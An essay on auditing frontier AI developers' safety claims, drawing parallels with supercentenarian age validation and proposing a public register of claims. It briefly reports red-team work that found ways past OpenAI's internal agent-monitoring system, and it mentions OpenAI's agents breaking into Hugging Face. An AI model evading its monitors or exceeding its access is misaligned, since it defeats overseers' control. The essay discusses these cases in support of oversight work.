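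Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside the companies, which probably reveals fewer trade secrets than a study of how a company does its research.

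It also helps if somebody checks the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of its draft so METR could compare them. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence behind it.

Halfway through METR's project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it. Companies' claims about this division need checking. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the check, but the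 public knows about it only because METR was free to mention it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed a scale for this kind of work in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). It has four AI Assurance Levels:

1. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They see some non-public information but rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can offer only limited confidence. This is close to the best existing practice.
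2. Auditors see more non-public information, check more of the company's statements for themselves, and look at how the whole company manages risk. Their confidence is moderate.
3. Auditors have deep enough access, for long enough, that the company would find it hard to hide a serious problem. Their confidence is high.
4. Auditors verify continuously, with methods designed to withstand active deception. Rival governments could rely on the result in a treaty.

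Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need methods that nobody has fully worked out. The main effect of each step up the scale is to reduce *s* in the limit above.

METR's project at Anthropic probably belongs near level 2. It went well beyond a test of one system, but a company that can decline requests and drop a planned check could still hide a serious problem. The scale measures how sure the auditor can be, and a reader may be much less sure. If every piece of evidence in a level 4 audit were redacted, the public would still have to trust the auditor.

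Assessors working inside a company can run their own tests as well as examine its existing records. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks looking for ways past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny summarised the work.

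### Who selects, pays and publishes

OpenAI set out its terms for external assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It chooses the assessors and offers to pay them in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish for confidential material and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more worrying, since a company and its assessor may disagree about what is accurate.

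The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members are AI developers, published guidance on third-party assessments in 2025. The guidance also assumes that the developer has already decided to bring in an assessor, and it largely leaves payment and publication to the contract between them. In both accounts, the developer chooses its assessor.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better on publication. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. But Anthropic can redact the evidence, so METR can publish a conclusion that it is unable to defend in public.

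Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It names the consultancy Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also has a large business helping clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation even if little of its revenue comes from Anthropic. METR has a milder version of the problem. It takes no fee, but it says that developers have given it access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

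There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone remeasure a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

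The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. A smokestack is also easier to remeasure than a company's research programme. Still, AI developers could copy the central pool without much trouble. They would pay into a fund, and somebody else would choose the assessor.

### Examining records without taking them away

A developer's most reasonable objection to opening its files is that copies could leak. American patent cases have long raised a similar worry, and courts often let one side's experts read the other's source code only on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, with strict limits on what they may print.

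An AI developer could likewise let an assessor work in a secure room on a machine that holds the logs. The assessor could run any analysis on them but leave with only notes and results. Someone would then have to check the notes for secrets. A neutral third party would be better for this than the developer, because the check would in effect give the developer a right to redact the notes.

Anthropic's arrangement has some of these features. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that the team's six members work on company hardware and have space in its offices. Anthropic can presumably see which files they open, which might help it guess what they suspect.

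An assessor working in a secure room may still be looking at the wrong thing. From 2010, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared engineers examined its source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board, chaired by a British cybersecurity official, reported that the engineers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. They had excellent access to the source code but could not link it to the finished software, because Huawei's process for turning one into the other was too inconsistent.

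### Staff as witnesses

Employees can tell an assessor which records exist, so they are the best protection against a developer showing only the records it chooses. They can also describe tests that the company considered but never ran. Interviews like METR's at Anthropic are more useful if the assessor chooses whom to interview, no manager sits in, and the employer does not learn who said what.

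Witnesses and assessors can both have interests in the outcome. Staff at AI companies often own shares, and assessors come from the same small profession as those staff. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how fragile this kind of evidence is. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They replied a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they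 had before.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

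Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

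The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal don't contradict each other, since someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can still disclose more than the rules allow. Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published the information it thinks the researchers mishandled. It may be unable to do so without disclosing it again.

The damage to the next assessor is much the same either way. OpenAI's remaining staff know that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, and they may not know what he did wrong, so cautious employees will say less. OpenAI and its assessors could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before any interviews, what staff may discuss and whom they can ask when they are unsure.

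### Why a developer would agree

People who claim to be 110 share their documents because they or their families want recognition. If they refuse, they lose only a place on a list of validated supercentenarians. Similarly, a developer that refuses to share its records keeps its customers unless someone penalizes it for refusing.

So far, developers have given access to their records mainly out of concern for their reputations. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and it gave METR more access than any law required. It was also selling shares to the public at the time. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast alarms people who worry about safety but may attract investors, so Anthropic might not open its files as readily for a finding that was only embarrassing. Concern for reputation is also least effective where access is needed most, because a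 developer with something to hide gains more from refusing.

Purchasing rules work even on companies that care little about reputation. The US government's FedRAMP programme has long made independent security assessments a normal condition of selling cloud services to federal agencies, and companies accept this because the contracts are valuable. A government or a large bank could require the same of AI developers, but only for the models it buys. Developers use some of the riskiest models internally and never sell them.

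Insurers have a direct interest in whether safety claims are true, because they pay when one is wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, already links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. This should work best for common, moderate losses, such as those caused by a customer service agent that promises refunds it should not. An insurer has no loss history for pricing a catastrophe and would cap its payout far below the damage, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough search of the developer's records.

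### What the law requires

Only law can compel a developer to share records it has decided to withhold. California, New York and the European Union all regulate what the largest developers disclose, but none of them outright requires a regular independent audit of a developer's safety claims.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Developers must describe how they use third parties, if they do | Much the same | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so; a voluntary code asks for independent evaluators |
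| False statements | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who work on the most serious risks | General state employment law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits.

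The Act puts some limits on withholding. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. This rule is sensible, but it probably wouldn't have covered METR's assessment, because the law did not require anyone to publish it.

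California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover disclosures to outside assessors such as METR, a gap that bears on the OpenAI case. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. An employee who shows METR a worrying document can't rely on this protection, even if the company invited METR in. New York's general law also protects reports to supervisors and public bodies. Extending protection to reports made to assessors the developer has engaged would be a small amendment.

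The EU's AI Act goes furthest on access. It lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so the developer does not choose the assessor. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers to use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the code's requirements, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The second exception may matter for some time, because few organisations can do this work.

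In the United States, the proposals discussed in 2026 differ mainly in how much choice they leave the developer. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which leaves each company to choose its own. Fathom, a non-profit, has urged states to license private verification organisations instead. Under a California bill of this kind from 2025, developers would have volunteered for certification in return for some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers would still compete for developers' business, much as the auditors in Gujarat did, unless the state assigned them.

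Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version of METR's report. A subpoena would override Anthropic's power to withhold records, but it could not obtain records that Anthropic never created, and it would show Congress only one company at one moment.

All of these proposals assume that there is a definite claim to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts this because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even an assessor with full access to a company's records would still have to decide what the company had claimed.

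## Running a public register of AI claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic were separate projects with separate terms. When a review ends, nobody has to check whether its findings still hold for the next model, and anyone who later finds contrary evidence has no obvious place to send it. A standing body could keep a register, a public list showing the status of each claim and the evidence behind it. It could recheck claims when new models come out and add contrary evidence as people submit it. It could also hold every developer to the same standard, which is difficult while each developer negotiates terms with its own assessor.

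A standing body can also keep a record of past mistakes. Lindberg's catalogue of disputed validations includes Ann Pouder, who died in 1917 and whom some organisations still call the first American supercentenarian. Alexander Graham Bell supposedly validated her age, but nobody knows what documents he used. Lindberg and Andrew Holmes found her baptismal record, which showed that she died at 109.

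A record of doubts about a claim helps only if someone acts on it. Lindberg writes that Shigechiyo Izumi stayed on most lists until the 2000s, long after researchers had questioned his age.

### What the GRG's list shows

The Gerontology Research Group's world list includes names, basic personal details, the source of each validation, and the dates of application and acceptance, though about 40 entries have only one date. Six people appear under initials or a label such as "Anonymous of Hyogo 1912", which protects their privacy but makes it very hard for an outsider to redo the check. An AI register would face the same problem with unreleased models listed under code names.

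The source column shows how much the list depends on a few people. Oliver Trim is named on about half of the entries, and Brian Hsu on more than a fifth, usually alongside Japan's health ministry. If Trim repeatedly made the same mistake in his research, it could affect about half the list.

The list omits the documents and the reasons for each decision. It also has no column for objections or withdrawals, so a reader who can't find a person on it can't tell whether the GRG refused the claim, removed it or never received it.

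Rivals have questioned the dates too. In *GRG*, a 2023 thread on a fan forum where some of the group's competitors post, MrCatlord, Ell and others complained that the GRG had backdated validations by seven years. One contributor to the case of Dolores Lauenroth said they had sent the last necessary document in April 2018, although the GRG dated her acceptance to early 2016. These are competitors' accusations, and the GRG may have had an innocent reason for its dates. An AI register could avoid such disputes by automatically timestamping every change and depositing a hash of the whole register each day.

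### LongeviQuest's charter

LongeviQuest's *Charter* sets out who decides on a claim, how they vote and which statuses a claim can have. A Global Validation Commission of three to nine people makes the final decision.

| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Validated | The claim has passed the whole procedure |
| Validation pending | An accredited group has accepted the claim, and the commission still has time to object |
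| Validation challenged | Commissioners have objected, and the public entry gives a timeline for a decision |
| Unvalidated, additional documentation needed | Required documents are missing or the evidence is too weak |
| Unvalidated, under review | Nobody has evaluated the claim enough to give it another status |
| Devalidated, disputed | Undefined in the charter; presumably a withdrawn validation where the true age remains uncertain |
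| Invalidated, debunked | Undefined in the charter; presumably a claim shown to be false |

When an accredited group validates a living person's age, the commissioners normally have seven days to object. A commissioner who objects must name the minimum standard that the case fails, and another commissioner must second the objection before the commission votes. Overruling the group requires two-thirds of the votes. A claim from an unaccredited researcher starts as unvalidated, and approving it also requires two-thirds of the votes.

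LongeviQuest's *Methodology* names five commissioners, and the charter sets a two-thirds majority of five at four votes. Three commissioners therefore can't reject a claim from an accredited group or accept one from an outsider. Some deference to experienced researchers is reasonable, but here it can decide whether a claim is accepted.

Reversing an old validation is much harder. Three commissioners must bring the challenge, and the vote must be unanimous. Suppose a validation is false and each of five commissioners independently has an 80% chance of voting against it. The commission would overrule it 74% of the time if it were new, but only 33% if it were old. Expanding the commission to nine members would reduce the chance of reversing an old error to 13%.

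Real commissioners are not independent either. Under the charter, each is expected to defend validations by their own organisation, though they must also put bias aside. The charter's table of votes requires every sitting commissioner to agree to a reversal, so a commissioner whose colleagues made the mistake can veto the correction.

Albano (2023), in *Global Validation Commission Unanimously Upholds Calment Age Record*, reports that the commission had reached this threshold only once by May 2023. That month it considered a 31-page report by Nikolay Zak and Philip Gibbs disputing Jeanne Calment's age, and voted unanimously to uphold her record. One commissioner called the report "conjectural and selective". Ben Meyers, LongeviQuest's chief executive, said the high threshold was deliberate and the process had worked as intended. There is a case for a high threshold, since a living record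 holder should not lose a title every time a rival finds an odd census entry.

The rule has not stopped LongeviQuest from making corrections. In December 2023 it announced that an independent researcher had disproved the validated age of Ada Sharp, once thought to be Australia's first supercentenarian. In 2024 it filed under "debunking" the case of Johnson Parks, who was long believed to have been the oldest living man when he died in 1998. The charter also lets a simple majority settle "past validation disputes", including disputes over a claim's status, and it is unclear when that rule applies instead of the unanimity rule.

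Still, these people died long before LongeviQuest existed. A harder test would be a living record holder whom a commissioner's own organisation had validated. Unanimity probably does protect errors when a commissioner has a reason to vote no.

Withdrawing a validation from a register of AI claims should be no harder than granting it, because a false assurance can do more damage than a false age. When a well-supported objection arrives, the claim's public status should change to "challenged" the same day. An ordinary majority should then be enough to withdraw the validation, and nobody who worked on the original decision should vote.

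Meyers does not sit on the commission, and the charter forbids him to appoint himself. But he appoints the presidents of LongeviQuest's regional subsidiaries, who appoint their commissioners. He nominates the one independent commissioner, whom a majority of the others must approve. He also appoints the Facilitator, who runs the meetings, holds the confidential files and can appoint or remove commissioners. With five commissioners, overruling the Facilitator takes four votes, and the commissioners cannot amend the charter without the Facilitator's agreement. The Facilitator is not allowed to decide cases, and there is no sign that Meyers has tried to influence a case. In an AI register, though, a developer that won over the chief executive could gradually change who sat on the commission.

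### Who is the oldest living man?

As of November 2026, the GRG and LongeviQuest still disagreed about whether Ken Weeks or João Marinho Neto, who is exactly a year older, was the oldest living man.

LongeviQuest validated Marinho Neto's age on 26 October 2024, a month before he became the oldest living man. It says Gabriel Ainsworth and Iara Souza checked his age with help from his family. Its profile of him gives his parents' names, their birth years and where they married in 1899, so somebody has probably seen records, but the profile does not identify any.

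The Gerontology Research Group (GRG) accepted Marinho Neto as the oldest living man in November 2024, but within a year it treated the title as unsettled. *Josino Levino Ferreira (1913-2025)*, the group's obituary of a man six months younger than Marinho Neto, called Ferreira "a candidate for the title" and the oldest man whose age the group had itself documented. The following May, the group gave a lack of documents as its reason.

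That is a respectable reason for withholding validation, but the group applies it unevenly. At least seven Japanese entries on its world list give the health ministry as the only source, although a ministry with access to family registers is a better authority than a competitor. Doubts about the researcher don't seem to explain the decision, because the Gerontology Research Group's *List of validated supercentenarians in Brazil* credits Ainsworth, apparently the same man, with work on three earlier cases.

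Rivalry may also have played a part. In its notice of Ilie Ciocan's death, the Gerontology Research Group called him the oldest man validated by an "independent non-profit scientific research organization", a description that excludes LongeviQuest, a business.

The Brazilian list still shows Marinho Neto as accepted, and his Gerontology Research Group (GRG) profile still lists him as the world's oldest living man. Someone checking only the GRG's website could therefore find support for either man. If the GRG has withdrawn its validation, it should have changed all three pages and dated the withdrawal. LongeviQuest could do more to end the dispute by giving the GRG its file, with the family's consent.

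### One body or several

Competition between validators helped expose some old errors. A single body would have had less reason to look for its own mistakes. The GRG had validated Matthew Beard in 2003, and LongeviQuest reopened his case 20 years later. LongeviQuest also reopened the case of Charlie Phillips, once the oldest known living man.

But several bodies can look more independent of each other than they are, and three organisations could endorse an age that only one of them had examined. Four of LongeviQuest's five commissioners used to work with the GRG. The European Supercentenarian Organisation automatically recognises LongeviQuest's validations, though it labels them as LongeviQuest's.

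Rivalry also splits up the evidence. On the forum, a researcher from a Latin American group said the group had sent the GRG partial files on two Colombian men in early 2021. By the time the group had the rest, it had stopped sending documents to the GRG, which it thought was doing nothing with them. One of the men died while the GRG still listed his case as pending.

Money is a weakness of both kinds of organisation. The Gerontology Research Group asks for donations to pay for research, travel and its website. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Meyers* describes LongeviQuest as "fully funded" by Meyers, who put research first and planned to develop the business later, and mentions the data's value to drug companies. LongeviQuest therefore depends on Meyers's willingness to pay, and once it has customers it may want its database to look as large and reliable as possible. Under the charter, LongeviQuest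 can agree to preserve a former organisation's ability to restart if LongeviQuest closes.

Checking AI claims takes more labour than volunteers could supply. METR's project at Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Checking 50 claims a year this thoroughly would take about 30 full-time assessors. Developers could pay for them through a central pool like the one in Gujarat. A compulsory levy based on a developer's size would be safer than a fee for each listing, because the register would earn nothing extra by pleasing developers. Restricting assessors from taking jobs with developers they recently examined would also help.

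A single register with several assessors would probably work best. The keeper would maintain the format and the archive but not judge claims, and each assessor's verdict would appear separately, with its source. In an age register run this way, Marinho Neto's entry would show that LongeviQuest validated him in October 2024, that Guinness relied on LongeviQuest, and that the GRG relied on Guinness before it said it lacked documents. Readers would see one investigation and a later objection, and would not mistake Guinness's acceptance for a second investigation.

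### AI registers that already exist

The nearest thing to such a register in AI began as mathematician Thomas Bloom's private list of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. There were more than a thousand, and Bloom found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he began collecting them in early 2023 for his own use, then put a couple of hundred on a website without expecting many visitors. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* later reported 1,179 problems.

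In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Bloom objected that the post badly misrepresented the results, because he marked a problem "open" when he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. Weil deleted the post.

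The searches were useful because they let Bloom correct his records, but Weil's claim was false. It was based on reading "open" as "unsolved", much like reading "unvalidated" as "false". Bloom could correct the claim within days because he kept the list and knew what he meant by "open". Without the list, each mathematician who could have exposed the mistake might have known about only one or two of the ten problems.

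The mathematician Terence Tao hosts a public wiki that classifies AI contributions to these problems. It separates solutions that an AI produced alone from joint work with people, searches that found an older proof, and translations of existing proofs into Lean. These distinctions matter because, as Tao has noted, many of the solutions that AI produced alone turned out to resemble a published proof of a very similar result. The wiki depends on people reporting their own work, so it lists many more successes than failures.

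Epoch AI (2026) avoids this problem on its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark page because it chose the 68 problems in advance. The page lists every solution, whether or not AI was involved, and shows that 17 problems had been solved by the end of October and 51 remained. For its own runs, Epoch AI gives the model and the date, with links to the Lean proof and the full transcript where these are public. It also notes that every model it had tested had a knowledge cutoff of June or earlier, before any of the problems were solved, so their training data should not have contained the answers.

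Governments also keep registers of AI systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020 to tell residents which algorithms the cities use and for what. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which their suppliers will largely fill in themselves. These registers help people find out that a system exists, but neither they nor the public incident databases test claims about it.

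The mathematical registers work well because anyone can read a proof. For a claim about safeguards or internal productivity, the register would have to state which evidence readers cannot see.

### A specimen entry

Anthropic's statement about AI and its own research, from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, is a good test because an outside assessor read both versions. An entry might look like this:

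| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Made by and date | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| System | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, with exact versions to be added |
| Evidence from the developer | Internal measures of the speed-up |
| Evidence from elsewhere | No direct measurement; public test scores of released models bear on it indirectly |
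| Withheld | The private report, in which Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible |
| Assessor | METR, which read the private report |
| Payer | Nobody paid METR a fee; Anthropic has given it model access and free tokens |
| Status | Not verifiable from available records |
| Reason | METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one measure, too close to 2 to settle the matter, and outsiders cannot check the data |
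| Objections | METR, November 2026: "roughly two" would have been more informative |
| Expires | 15 January 2027, or when Anthropic starts using a more capable model, if that is earlier |

Assessors could disagree about the claim's status. A lenient assessor could accept it because 1.97 is less than 2, but a single estimate that close to the limit can't show which side the true figure is on. A strict assessor might call the wording misleading, since Anthropic acknowledged a possibility in the private version that it left out of the public one. The entry gives both the estimate and the difference in wording so that readers can judge for themselves.

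Quoting the claim exactly prevents the developer from later saying it meant something narrower, but it does not make a vague claim precise. Before listing this one, the keeper should ask Anthropic which two quantities "a factor of 2" compares and which measurement would prove the claim wrong. If Anthropic declines to answer, the entry should record that.

The keeper also has to choose which claims to list. If developers chose, they would submit the claims they expected to be validated. The keeper could open an entry for each main claim in every system card and risk report from the largest developers, whether or not the developer cooperated.

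### Why entries must expire

A correct entry for someone who died at 112 stays correct, though new evidence may show that the validation was wrong. An entry for a living person can go out of date, so somebody has to keep checking that the person is alive. The European Supercentenarian Organisation uses the term "limbo" for a person who has gone unreported for at least a year and may have died.

AI entries need something similar. A developer can retire a model and reuse its name, and users can find better prompts for a model that has not changed at all. The time limit should depend on the claim:

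- A machine-checked proof needs no expiry date.
- A test score remains true of the version tested, but the register should mark it as historical when customers can no longer get that version.
- A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should lapse after a few months, or at once if the developer publishes the weights or somebody finds a much better way to draw the ability out.
- A safety record should cover a fixed period and stay pending for about three months after it ends, given how late OpenAI found some of its June incidents.

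The register should keep expired entries visible with their last status, because a developer's old claims are useful evidence of how far to trust its new ones.

The register should show "not verifiable from available records" as prominently as "validated", and in words, because readers might take a warning colour to mean "false". The GRG leaves unproven claims off its list, which works tolerably well for ages because few people need to know about a claim that failed. If an AI register did the same, readers could not tell a claim that assessors had examined and failed to confirm from one that nobody had examined.

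It should also give the reason, which might be that nobody made the necessary record, that the developer refused to share it, or that no existing test could settle the question.

### Advertising and delay

A list of accepted claims partly serves to advertise the people on it. LongeviQuest issues validation certificates, and it gave Marinho Neto a commemorative plaque in December 2024 and a trophy the following May. Such awards are harmless, even kind, when the recipient is 112, though they presumably make a later reversal more embarrassing for everyone involved. An AI company would print "independently validated" on its sales material and leave out the narrow claim the assessor had confirmed.

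The keeper could limit the register's advertising value by issuing no badges or overall scores. It could also trademark the register's name and license it only to developers who quote the claim in full, with the model version, status and expiry date. Listing failed and unverifiable claims would make it harder to treat inclusion as praise. Some advertising value would and should remain, because the hope of recognition is one of the few reasons for a developer to cooperate when no law requires it.

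Delay is the more serious objection. Ken Weeks waited three and a half months between application and acceptance, and the GRG's Brazilian list includes a woman whose application took more than eight years. In the specimen entry, METR's correction came about three months after the claim. By then Anthropic had probably begun using a more capable model, in which case the entry would already have expired.

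LongeviQuest's seven-day rule is fast because an accredited group's claim stands unless somebody objects. This would work badly for developers' safety claims because the people who might object usually can't see the evidence. An AI register could publish each claim as "pending" on the day the developer makes it, with whatever evidence the developer supplies. Assessors could check a Lean proof within hours and repeat a public benchmark within days. They would reserve slow investigations for claims where a mistake could kill people. A developer that wanted to rely on such a claim at release would have to give assessors access before the announcement.
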